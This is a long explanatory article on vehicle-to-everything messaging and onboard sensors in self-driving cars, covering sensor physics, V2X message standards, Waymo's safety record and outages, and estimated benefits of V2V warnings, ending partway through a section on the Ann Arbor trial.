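# Vehicle-to-everything communication and onboard sensing in autonomous driving

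## What onboard sensors measure and what messages carry

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication is the exchange of radio messages between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment, pedestrians or a network. In onboard sensing, software works out what is near a self-driving vehicle from the signals of its cameras, lidar, radar and often microphones. A designer using both has to determine which facts about the road the vehicle can observe for itself and which it can learn only from messages. A vehicle can observe the position of the car directly ahead, but it needs a message to learn when a red light will turn green, unless the light has a countdown display. For many other facts, the answer is less clear and depends on what the sensors physically measure.

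### Cameras, lidar and radar

A camera records light from the scene and is the only one of the three main sensors that registers colour, so the vehicle relies on it for traffic lights, brake lights and most signs. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes cameras as informative and cheap, and lists lighting, weather and long-range accuracy as their weaknesses. Long-range accuracy is limited partly because a single camera measures an object's direction but not its distance, which software has to infer from apparent size, from motion or from a second camera mounted to one side. Distant objects also cover few pixels. With 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view, a pedestrian half a metre wide spans about 18 pixels at 100 metres and 9 at 200. A narrower lens extends the useful range to several hundred metres but takes in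 less of the road. At night a camera depends on headlamps and street lighting. A low sun or oncoming headlamps can saturate part of the image, fog reduces contrast, and raindrops on the lens blur the scene behind them.

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works by day or night. Most units send out short laser pulses, usually in the near infrared, and time the echo. The distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, so the echo from a surface 100 metres away arrives after about 670 billionths of a second. Repeating this in many directions produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Long-range automotive units reach roughly 200 to 300 metres, and less against dark surfaces, which return little light. The points also spread out with distance. Pulses sent a tenth of a degree apart land 17 centimetres apart at 100 metres and 35 at 200, and a child at the far end of the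 range may return only a handful of points. Fog, heavy rain and road spray scatter the pulses, which weakens the true echoes and adds false ones.

Radar does much the same with radio waves, typically at around 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 4 millimetres. It measures speed directly, whereas a camera has to compare successive images. An approaching object compresses the reflected wave (the Doppler effect), and at 77 gigahertz each metre per second of approach shifts the frequency by about 510 hertz. Radar measures only the part of the motion that points towards or away from the sensor, so a car crossing at a right angle produces almost no shift. Long-range units reach some 200 to 300 metres. Heavy rain weakens the signal, though far less than it weakens light, so Zhang and colleagues overstate slightly when they call radar immune to fog, rain and snow. Modern radars separate objects in distance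 to within centimetres but are worse at separating them by angle, because a beam one degree wide is 1.7 metres across at 100 metres, about half a lane.

These ranges are approximate for an open road in fair weather, and they vary widely between products. Vehicles usually combine the sensors because they fail in different conditions. Darkness impairs cameras but not lidar, while fog impairs both but has little effect on radar. Some vehicles add ultrasonic sensors for the last few metres of parking, or thermal cameras, which detect pedestrians at night by their body heat.

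Combining sensors does not solve occlusion, the blocking of a sensor's view by a building, vehicle or other object. Visible and infrared light travel in straight lines and stop at the first opaque surface, and metal and concrete block radar's 4-millimetre waves almost as well. Sensors can sometimes detect objects beyond a partial obstruction. A camera can see through the windows of the car ahead, and radar can sometimes bounce off the road beneath that car and detect the vehicle in front of it. These methods mostly fail behind a parked van or the corner of a house, and doubling the sensor's range does not reveal the hidden area. Microphones are a partial exception because sound bends around corners, so a siren is often audible before the ambulance is visible. V2X radio, with a wavelength of about 5 centimetres, also weakens behind buildings, but reflections and bending often carry enough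 of the signal around a corner for a receiver to use.

### What the messages contain

Most of the message formats come from SAE International, an engineering society that writes them for the United States, and ETSI, a standards organisation that writes them for Europe. SAE's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024) defines more than thirty types, though several are still empty placeholders. Five kinds of message matter most for driving.

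| Kind of message | United States | Europe | Usual sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Basic Safety Message (BSM) | Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) | Vehicle |
| Event warning | Road Side Alert, Emergency Vehicle Alert | Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM) | Vehicle or roadside unit |
| Signal phase and map | SPAT and MAP | SPATEM and MAPEM | Roadside unit |
| Shared detections | Sensor Data Sharing Message (SDSM) | Collective Perception Message (CPM) | Vehicle or roadside unit |
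| Manoeuvre request | Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Message (MSCM) | Manoeuvre Coordination Message (MCM) | Vehicle or roadside unit |

Vehicles mainly send status messages, which broadcast their position, speed, heading and braking to anyone in range. In the United States, a vehicle typically sends ten a second when the radio channel is not congested. In Europe, the rate depends on how the vehicle is moving. Under the rules that ETSI published in November 2023, a vehicle sends between one and ten messages a second. Within those limits, it sends a new message when its heading has changed by more than 4 degrees, its position by more than 4 metres or its speed by more than 0.5 metres per second since the last one. A car waiting at a light therefore transmits once a second. A car travelling at a steady 50 km/h covers 4 metres in 0.29 seconds, so it sends about three messages a second. A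 car braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, slows by 0.5 metres per second in under a tenth of a second, so it sends the full ten messages a second if the channel has room. Phones and other personal devices can send a separate, similar message for pedestrians, cyclists and road workers.

Lidar measures where another car is relative to the ego vehicle, the vehicle whose perception is under discussion. A status message instead gives the sender's estimate of its own global position, usually from satellite navigation. The ego vehicle has to compare that with an estimate of its own position, so errors in both estimates affect the result. An ordinary satellite receiver can be off by several metres, and a traffic lane is only about 3.5 metres wide. Zhang and colleagues note that correction signals reduce the error to centimetres, but that tunnels and streets between tall buildings degrade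 the measurement again. SAE's message set includes a message used only to send such corrections to passing vehicles.

Event warnings give drivers early notice of things they would want to know. SAE International lists "bridge icing ahead" and "train coming" as typical contents of a roadside alert, and the alert for emergency vehicles also includes whether the siren and light bar are on. Another type warns that a vehicle is about to enter an intersection without the right of way. Either that vehicle or the infrastructure may send the warning, so a roadside unit (a radio, sometimes with sensors, fixed beside the road) could warn about a car that has no radio.

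Signal phase and map messages are used together. The signal phase message gives the current state of each active movement at a traffic light, with estimates of the earliest, most likely and latest times it will change. This range suits signals that respond to traffic and so have no fixed timetable. The map message describes the geometry of the intersection lane by lane, and shared identifiers link each light to the lanes it governs. SAE International added a simpler message for South Korea that carries the signal state without the map. SAE warns that this version may not suit precise control of an autonomous vehicle, because the receiver has to work out which light applies to which lane. Vehicles can also send messages to the signal. For example, a bus or an ambulance may send a request for priority, and the signal replies with the status of that request.

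Shared detections describe objects that the sender has sensed, including those that cannot transmit. SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022) sets out the American format for both vehicles and roadside units. The US Federal Highway Administration's brief *Cooperative Driving Automation Transportation Systems Management and Operations Strategies and Use Cases* gives a simple example, in which a heavy vehicle at an intersection hides a pedestrian from an approaching car. A roadside camera or lidar can see the pedestrian, and the roadside unit sends the detection to the car.

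Manoeuvre messages are the least settled of the five. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) was still comparing draft formats from French, German and other European research projects. In the basic exchange, a vehicle that needs room, say to change lanes, sends a request with the trajectory it wants, and the affected vehicles accept, refuse or propose something else. A vehicle can also start the exchange by offering to make room. A vehicle that agrees to give way can signal this without a separate reply, by reporting its new path in its ordinary status messages.

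### Direct messages and the mobile network

All these formats specify the contents of a message but not the radio that carries it. SAE International first wrote its dictionary for DSRC, a family of direct radio technologies derived from Wi-Fi. SAE now also allows ordinary mobile networks and C-V2X, a rival family derived from mobile telephony. The "C" stands for cellular, but C-V2X includes a direct mode that needs no base station.

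A direct message travels by radio from sender to receiver, without a subscription or network coverage, and reaches anyone in range, generally less than 1,000 metres. Data sent over a mobile network goes from the vehicle to a base station, then through a server to the recipient, who may be on the other side of the country. This route takes longer and fails where there is no coverage. The delay hardly matters for a road closure or a new map, but it does for a status message, which quickly loses its value. When vehicles broadcast status messages directly, ETSI limits the messages' lifetime in the network to one second.

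Most self-driving fleets already use the mobile network. Operators use it to dispatch vehicles and send map and software updates, and remote staff use it to send guidance to stuck vehicles. Ordinary cars also use it for warnings. Since 2016, Volvo has sold cars that report slippery roads to other Volvos well beyond the range of direct radio. But a connected fleet may still exchange no messages with a car in the next lane that uses a different service or none.

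### Four classes of cooperation

The same radio can support different degrees of cooperation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (J3216, 2025) sorts them into four classes, A to D, by how much the participants commit to one another. SAE International adds that the document should not be taken to imply that automated driving needs such cooperation to be safe.

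In Class A cooperation, called status-sharing, the sender reports where it is and what it perceives. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives the example of a device at a crosswalk that informs nearby vehicles of an approaching pedestrian. An automated vehicle may combine this information with its own sensor data when it plans how to pass the crosswalk. As with brake lights, the sender requests nothing in return, and the receiver can ignore the information.

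Connected Automated Driving's *Glossary* (2024) defines Class B, intent-sharing, as information about the sender's own planned actions, which others may use or not. For example, a car approaching a side road where it could turn or carry straight on might broadcast its planned path. This gives a car waiting to pull out more information than an indicator, which drivers forget to use and sometimes leave flashing. Traffic signals fall into both classes, since J3216 treats the current phase as a state and the coming timing as an intent.

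In agreement-seeking cooperation (Class C), participants propose plans for one another and accept or reject them. FHWA's *Integrated Highway Prototype Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* (2025) describes a merge negotiated this way on a closed oval track in Florida. Two cars were driving in formation on the main lane when a third, in the merge lane, sent the leader a request to join. The leader accepted, and the third car followed the negotiated trajectory into the lane. Cars could join at the front or rear of the line but not in the middle, and FHWA lists object detection and avoidance among the functions that could still be added. An agreement does not relieve participants of the duty to watch the road. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) states that a participant may depart from the plan, and that all the others must keep driving competently whatever it does.

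In Class D, prescriptive cooperation, one party directs and the other complies, as drivers do when a police officer waves them into a lane. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge in which roadside infrastructure determines how the two streams combine and instructs the automated vehicles. ETSI would reserve such instructions for senders with special permission, such as police, rescue services and road maintenance crews, and would still have the receiving vehicle check each one before acting. ETSI notes that a red light or a speed limit sent by radio already works as such an instruction.

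The upper two classes, agreement-seeking and prescriptive cooperation, apply only when a machine is in charge of the driving. The SAE summary that FHWA reprints therefore excludes them for driver-assistance systems, which a person supervises and can override at any moment. Status and intent messages still apply to these systems but may not always improve detection, partly because the driver can override the system and partly because its sensing is more limited than that of vehicles that drive themselves.

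### Three kinds of added fact

Compared with what onboard sensors measure, the contents of these messages fall into three kinds. The first is facts about things hidden from the ego vehicle's sensors, such as a car behind a building, a pedestrian in front of a lorry, or ice beyond a bend. A sensor in the right place would register them, and the message supplies information from such a position.

Even when a vehicle is in full view, sensors cannot directly measure what it is about to do. When a driver or a computer commands the brakes, the car takes a moment to slow. In the first 0.2 seconds of braking at 6 metres per second squared, it loses 1.2 metres per second, and the gap to a follower at constant speed closes by only 12 centimetres. Radar can measure the change once it happens. A camera may detect the brake lights sooner, if nothing blocks them, but they do not show how hard the car is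 braking. A message can carry the command and its strength before the car has noticeably slowed. A plan to turn may exist several seconds before the car's movement shows it. Self-driving vehicles constantly predict such plans from position and speed, but these predictions are guesses about something the other vehicle already has on record. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) argues that vehicles need accurate knowledge of one another's intentions to coordinate manoeuvres successfully.

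Sensors cannot detect an agreement before the vehicles have made it. When two cars reach a narrowing together, who goes first is not settled until one yields. Human drivers settle this with a wave, a flash of the headlamps or a slight hesitation, and an automated vehicle can partly do the same by slowing early and watching how the other responds. Messages let the two vehicles agree explicitly on the order, speeds and timing while both are still some distance from the narrowing.

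## Driverless taxis that rely on onboard sensing

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, carries passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities. Very few of the cars around these taxis broadcast status messages, so the taxis have to use their own sensors to work out where other road users are and what they are likely to do. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million driverless miles (about 437 million kilometres). No other company offers stronger evidence that a vehicle can drive well in a city without messages from other vehicles.

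### Sensors that cover for one another

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of external microphones. According to Waymo (2024), the sensors' overlapping views reach up to 500 metres all around the vehicle. The previous generation, on Jaguar cars, has 29 cameras by Waymo's count. Each new camera has 17 megapixels, and Waymo (2026) says that covering the same surroundings with 5- or 8-megapixel cameras would take more of them.

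Overlapping coverage helps when one kind of sensor fails. If spray covers a camera, lidar and radar still measure where nearby objects are. Near the vehicle, short-range lidars cover the same areas as the cameras, so the software can tell how far away a detected object is, such as an opening car door. Waymo also fits sensor-cleaning systems, since there is no driver to wipe a lens.

Lidar and radar cannot replace cameras for reading traffic lights because they do not register colour. If a low sun or a tall lorry hides a signal from one camera, the vehicle must use another camera's view or slow down and wait. A signal phase message would give the vehicle the light's state independently of its cameras.

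The vehicle also carries a detailed three-dimensional map, which Waymo's staff make before service begins in an area. In its safety report, Waymo (2020) explains that the software finds the vehicle's position by comparing this map with live sensor data rather than relying on satellite navigation. This avoids the errors of several metres that can affect the positions in status messages. The map includes the locations of traffic lights, so the software can look for them in the right place. When the sensors detect a change to a road, the vehicle can reroute itself and alert Waymo's operations centre, which passes the change on to the rest of the fleet.

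### What the vehicles receive by radio

Such updates count as V2X in the broad sense. Waymo's 2020 safety report describes encrypted cellular links that let its vehicles request information about road conditions from the operations team. Waymo says its vehicles "do not rely on a constant connection to operate safely" and remain responsible for the driving at all times.

It is harder to establish whether direct messages affect the vehicles' decisions. Waymo's published sensor lists include no radio for them, but such lists could easily omit one, and Waymo does not appear to have said publicly whether its vehicles use one.

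Hardly any of the cars around Waymo's vehicles transmit messages, and only some traffic signals do. Messages from other cars can therefore explain almost none of Waymo's safety record, even if its own vehicles have receivers.

### The safety record

Waymo publishes its crash rate beside an estimate for human drivers. The estimate starts from police records in the counties where Waymo operates and leaves out freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo weights the estimate towards the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the injury figure because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes never reach police records.

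On this basis, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance, while Waymo's vehicles had about 180, or 82% fewer. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the figures are about 58 and 3, a reduction of 95%. A standard (Poisson) calculation that treats the human rate as exact gives 95% confidence intervals for these reductions of roughly 79% to 85% for all injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the serious ones. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

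An outside study found a smaller but still large difference. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, which few human drivers would mention to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads, involving several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Of the 159 crashes they kept, which included doubtful cases, 64 involved Waymo vehicles without a human driver.

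Waymo's driverless taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly above the human rate, but that comparison is based on two crashes.

The choice of comparison group matters most in San Francisco. Waymo assumes that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, not just the busy districts where the taxis concentrate, and does not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's latest rate for the area, 0.67, is 90% below its human benchmark and 47% below the IIHS one. The taxis look safer than human drivers in both comparisons,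 but the size of the advantage is much less certain than Waymo's confidence intervals suggest.

Neither comparison isolates the sensors' contribution. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, told Claims Journal (2026) that the vehicles do not get distracted or drunk and, as far as he knows, do not speed. Those traits might make a computer a good deal safer than a human driver even if its view of the road were no better. The vehicles also drive only on roads Waymo has mapped and can get help from remote staff. About half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

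Most of the evidence comes from hardware older than Waymo's sixth-generation sensors. Waymo did not open the Ojai, a minivan with these sensors, to selected riders until late May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026).

### The crashes that remain

Waymo's breakdown by crash type gives some idea of where V2X messages might still help. The figures show its injury crashes to June 2026 beside the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The types listed account for 167 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes.

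| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
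| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | −85% |

Engineers often propose V2V warnings for intersections, where buildings and other vehicles block the view. In 271 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. If V2V warnings had prevented all 15, Waymo's injury crashes would have fallen by about 8%. The number may be low partly because Waymo's vehicles slow down where traffic could be hidden, which makes trips longer but doesn't require a radio.

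Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of the total. Waymo does not publish which vehicle struck the other, but the smaller IIHS sample gives an indication. Teoh and colleagues counted 2 two-vehicle crashes in which the Waymo vehicle ran into the car ahead and 13 in which another car ran into the Waymo vehicle. Waymo's rate of running into the car ahead was 91% below that of human drivers. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% below, but the confidence interval just includes no difference.

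Receiving messages would do little to help a robotaxi avoid most of the 13. Sending them might help, since a status message could warn the car behind that the taxi was braking. But that car would need a receiver, and its driver or automatic brakes would have to respond in time.

IIHS researchers also judged the Waymo vehicle to be the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in another 5. It was stationary before the impact in 28. Other people's driving therefore seems to cause most of the remaining crashes, though the researchers relied on the companies' own descriptions, which often lacked detail.

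Neither set of figures establishes how many of the crashes would have been prevented by vehicle-to-everything messages. The figures do not include whether a building or vehicle hid the other road user, when the taxi's sensors first detected the danger, or whether the other party could have transmitted. To estimate the number, researchers would have to reconstruct each crash and replay it with a message added.

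Waymo simulated fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Rerunning the remaining 18% with vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) status messages would give at least a rough measure of what V2V adds to good sensors.

### The dispute over cameras alone

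Tesla is trying to run driverless taxis with cameras and no lidar or radar. A single neural network turns the camera images into steering and other driving commands, an approach known as end-to-end. Cameras are cheap, and supporters point out that people drive mainly by sight.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues that better AI cannot make up for missing information. "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much", he said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He said that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. Axios points out that the argument also suits Waymo commercially, because it would set a higher standard for newer rivals to meet.

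Tesla's record is too short to show whether its driverless taxis are safer than human drivers. Electrek put its total at about 380,000 unsupervised miles in July 2026. A fleet with the human crash rate in the IIHS study would average only one or two crashes over that distance and would have about a one-in-five chance of having none.

The two sides disagree about how well a vehicle can measure objects in view, not about how it detects hidden ones, and neither side's argument depends on messages from other cars.

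### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major roads. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days later, the company's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every car stops and then takes its turn. In some cases, the software first sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

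Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many vehicles requested checks at once that a backlog formed. Some taxis stood still while they waited for a response, adding to the congestion on already jammed streets. City officials were urging residents to stay at home, and Waymo paused its service. It directed its vehicles to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

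Waymo did not say how many requests there were or how long the replies took, but a made-up example shows how quickly such a backlog can build. Suppose 50 workers each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they clear 100 a minute. They can easily keep up with 90 requests a minute, but if 120 arrive, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new request will wait six minutes before a worker starts on it.

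The remote workers do not drive the vehicles. According to a Waymo post quoted by The Autopian, they can mark a lane as closed, ask the vehicle to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path, which the software then evaluates. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Waymo told Senator Ed Markey it does not use remote driving. The closest it comes is a procedure that lets some American staff prompt a stopped vehicle to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, which Waymo said nobody had used outside training.

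A roadside radio would probably have been of limited help. It usually shares a power supply with the traffic signal, so without a battery it would have failed too. A vehicle that received no message could not have told whether the radio was broken or the intersection had never had one. With a battery, the radio could have broadcast that the signal was off, using a code in the signal phase message. This would have confirmed what the cameras already showed, within a fraction of a second and without a remote worker. It would not have settled which of the waiting cars should go next, and police officers were directing traffic by hand at some intersections.

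Waymo began updating its vehicles with information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This was cheaper than having the city install a battery and a radio at each affected intersection, because one notice covers them all. An outage covers a whole district and often lasts for hours, so a notice sent over the mobile network can arrive a minute late without much harm. The mobile network also needs power, but many base stations have batteries or generators.

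The power cut therefore showed that the vehicles depended on a network and on the people at the other end of it. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that V2V radios in the surrounding cars would have removed the need for confirmation. The vehicles could still stop safely without an answer, as promised in the 2020 safety report, but a vehicle that has stopped safely for its passengers may still block an ambulance.

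### Sirens, emergency scenes and digital alerts

Waymo's vehicles detect emergency vehicles by sound as well as sight. Microphones sit around the sensor dome on the roof, where they can pick up a siren and estimate its direction while limiting wind noise. Waymo reports that its vehicles can often tell which way a siren is moving before the emergency vehicle comes into view. The vehicles then use their cameras to look for the flashing lights.

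According to the 2020 safety report, the microphones have a range of up to hundreds of feet. An ambulance travelling at 60 km/h covers 100 metres (about 330 feet) in six seconds, which is usually enough time for a taxi to pull over but not to choose another street. A siren also does not indicate where the ambulance will turn or stop.

Parked emergency vehicles have caused more trouble. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, head of the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles obstructing emergency crews. According to Claims Journal, his letter described vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Most of these cues are plainly visible. The sensors may well have detected them but the software failed to interpret them,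 so more sensors would not necessarily have helped.

Waymo has had similar trouble with closed and flooded roads. In May 2026 it recalled thousands of taxis over a software fault that could let them drive onto flooded roads. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 because they could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving. These faults may add little to a crash rate, but in such cases a warning from outside the taxi could keep it away from a scene its software might misread.

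HAAS Alert, a Chicago company, sells warnings of this kind. Its Safety Cloud service collects the locations of emergency vehicles, tow trucks and work zones and sends them to drivers' dashboards and navigation apps. eMobility+'s *HAAS Alert Joins Alliance for Automotive Innovation to Advance Connected Roadway Safety* (2025) describes the alerts as travelling over cellular networks, so a taxi could receive them without a V2V radio. The company has offered the service to driverless fleets in *Robotaxis to Get Boost from Safety Cloud®*. In July 2026, Axios' *Digital emergency alerts could help reroute robotaxis* (2026) still described rerouting robotaxis as a possible use of the technology, not a current one.

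These alerts are better suited to rerouting than to split-second decisions. If one arrives three seconds late, an ambulance travelling at 60 km/h is already 50 metres from the reported position. That error is serious for a taxi about to enter the same intersection, though it makes little difference to one choosing a route half a mile away. The service also covers only emergency vehicles whose agencies have joined it, so a taxi cannot treat the absence of an alert as proof that the road is clear.

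A direct message from the ambulance would give a nearby taxi a much more recent report of the ambulance's position, even where traffic noise drowned out the siren. Both vehicles would need compatible radios, and the taxi would still need its microphones and cameras to detect ambulances without such a radio.

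## Warning of a car hidden behind a building

Unlike an ambulance, an ordinary car approaching a crossing behind a building has no siren to warn other drivers. This is the simplest case for V2V, and a little geometry is enough to estimate how much a message helps.

### When the cars come into view

Two cars approach a crossing at right angles. A building fills the angle between the roads, and its corner stands 5 metres from the path of each car. The paths cross at the conflict point. If the ego vehicle is x metres from that point and the other car is y metres from it, the straight line between them just clears the corner when

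5/x + 5/y = 1

At greater distances the building blocks the view. If both cars drive at 50 km/h and would arrive at the same time, x and y are equal and the equation gives 10 metres for both. Each car covers that distance in 0.7 seconds.

Suppose the ego vehicle takes half a second to detect the other car and apply its brakes, then slows at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. From 50 km/h, it travels 7 metres before it starts to slow and another 14 while braking, about 21 metres in all. With only 10 metres available, it reaches the conflict point at about 44 km/h.

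The ego vehicle can avoid this without a radio by approaching more slowly. If it drives at about 27 km/h and the other car is still doing 50 km/h, it is 7.7 metres from the conflict point when the other car comes into view, which is just enough distance to stop. At 20 km/h it can stop in 5 metres, and from 5 metres away it can see the whole length of the side road, so it is safe however fast the other car is going.

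These figures are calculated without the cars' length and width, so the true safe speeds are somewhat lower, and lower still on a wet road. Slowing from 50 to 27 km/h and speeding up again, at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared, adds about a second and a half to the trip. This delay hardly matters at one corner, but a route through an old town centre may have dozens of them.

### What a message adds

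Radio can reach the other car while the building still hides it. In *Performance analysis of Vehicle-to-Vehicle communications for critical tasks in autonomous driving*, Parra, Corrales and colleagues cite measurements at four urban intersections where direct radio worked reliably over 85 to 115 metres without a line of sight. If the cars are 85 metres apart in a straight line, each is 60 metres, or 4.3 seconds, from the conflict point. The ego vehicle learns of the other car about 3.6 seconds before its sensors could detect it. It can then brake at little more than 1 metre per second squared, as a driver might when approaching a red light, and cross a second after the other car.

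Parra and colleagues also drove two cars towards each other over an arched bridge, where the crest hid each from the other. On three passes, the camera detected the oncoming car at 38 to 47 metres and the radar at 5 to 21 metres, while the radio link became reliable at 81 to 86 metres. With each car travelling at about 30 km/h, the radio gave roughly two and a half seconds more warning than the camera. The test involved only two cars, so it does not show how the radio would perform in heavy traffic.

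With messages from hidden cars, the ego vehicle could approach the blind corner at 50 km/h and slow down only when another car was coming. This works only if every car that might come out of the side road transmits. Until the ego vehicle can rely on that, it still has to slow to 27 km/h, and messages are extra protection in case it misjudges the corner.

Cyclists and pedestrians seldom carry transmitters either, but a slower road user on a collision course is closer to the conflict point and so comes into view earlier. For a cyclist riding at 20 km/h along the other car's path, the ego vehicle could approach at about 42 km/h. A pedestrian walking out past the same corner would be visible from 55 metres. The danger is greater when something nearer the lane hides the pedestrian. If a child runs out at 3 metres per second, half a metre beyond a van parked 1.5 metres from the car's path, the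 same calculation gives a safe speed of about 10 km/h. A radio in the car helps in this case only if another vehicle or a roadside unit detects the child and reports it.

Such obstructions are common in real crashes. In *Reducing Fatalities in Road Crashes in Japan, Germany, and USA with V2X-Enhanced-ADAS*, Feifel, Erdem and colleagues examined reconstructions of German crashes for Continental, a car parts supplier. Two seconds before impact, fixed objects hid 32% of crossing cars, 25% of crossing bicycles and 34% of crossing pedestrians. The true shares are higher, because the data leave out moving obstructions such as passing lorries.

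Even a car in full view can be hard to judge if it is moving slowly. Feifel and colleagues found that in 40% of crossing crashes caused by the other car, that car was travelling below 20 km/h. Onboard systems may ignore such cars to avoid braking for every driver who creeps up to a give-way line. A message reporting the other car's pedal use and wheel speeds could help the ego vehicle tell sooner whether its driver is pulling out.

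### The American estimates

*Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications* (Harding, Powell and colleagues, 2014), published by the regulator NHTSA, estimates what V2V warnings could do for human drivers and concentrates on two of them. Intersection movement assist warns a driver not to enter an intersection when a crossing vehicle is likely to hit the car. Left turn assist warns a driver not to turn across an oncoming vehicle, which a lorry waiting in the opposite lane may hide.

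| Warning | Relevant crashes a year | Deaths in them | Share of crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection movement assist | 757,000 | 1,637 | 41–55% |
| Left turn assist | 284,000 | 295 | 36–62% |

Harding and colleagues calculated that having both in every passenger vehicle would prevent 413,000 to 592,000 crashes a year and save 777 to 1,083 lives. That is 8% to 11% of the crashes that American police recorded and 2% to 3% of road deaths. The U.S. Department of Transportation quoted only the upper figures in its announcement. The report's lowest estimate is 25,000 crashes and 49 lives, for a scenario in which at most a quarter of new vehicles ever get the equipment. The benefit falls so steeply in that scenario because both cars need a radio.

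No carmaker was selling cars with these V2V warnings, so the researchers had no crash records to compare and used a driving simulator. In the intersection study, 144 people drove towards a crossing at 45 mph (72 km/h), where a stationary truck hid a car coming from the side at the same speed. When that car appeared, the two were 3.3 seconds from impact. Half the drivers received a warning. Another 96 people took part in a similar test of left turns. The researchers then used the drivers' reaction times and braking in a computer model that simulated thousands of conflicts with and without the warning. They checked the model against 50 real crashes in which both cars had recorded their speed and braking, and reported a good match.

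The estimates are reasonable for what warnings could do for sober drivers who heed them. Harding and colleagues left out crashes involving alcohol because they assumed that drunk drivers would not respond. They also assumed that drivers with the system would get into dangerous situations as often as before, though people might become more or less careful. The lower estimate for intersections reflects the fact that the prototypes gave no warning unless one of the cars was going at least 25 mph.

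The report's claim that sensors cannot provide these benefits is less convincing today. In 2014 NHTSA believed that no known camera or radar system could replicate either warning. Carmakers have since developed automatic brakes that respond to crossing and oncoming cars, and Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, tests how they respond to crossing cars. These brakes work only once the other car is in view, but that is early enough in some of the crashes that NHTSA expected V2V to prevent.

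### The Ann Arbor trial

NHTSA also tested the warnings on public roads. The Safety Pilot Model Deployment began in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in August 2012 and ran for a year with about 2,800 cars, lorries and buses. FHWA puts the road network at 73 lane-miles. About 2,400 of the vehicles carried a simple box that broadcast status messages but gave the driver no warnings, so that the fully equipped cars would have something to detect. Eight carmakers supplied 64 cars with built-in radios and warnings, and 127 people drove these for about six months each. Another 293 people had add-on warning devices in their own cars.

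The University of Michigan recruited drivers mainly through the city's schools and the university hospital, because people who live and work in the same few places meet often. Equipped cars therefore met far more often than the same number would have if scattered at random across the state.

Nodine, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications*, used video from the cars to judge whether the warnings were justified. In the first six months, 61% of the intersection warnings were false. Cars on overpasses and motorway ramps triggered many of these, because their paths crossed the ego vehicle's on a flat map but not on the ground. After the carmakers changed the software, 6% were false. A further 22% concerned a car at the intersection that posed no threat, for example one coming from the right while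 the driver was turning right.

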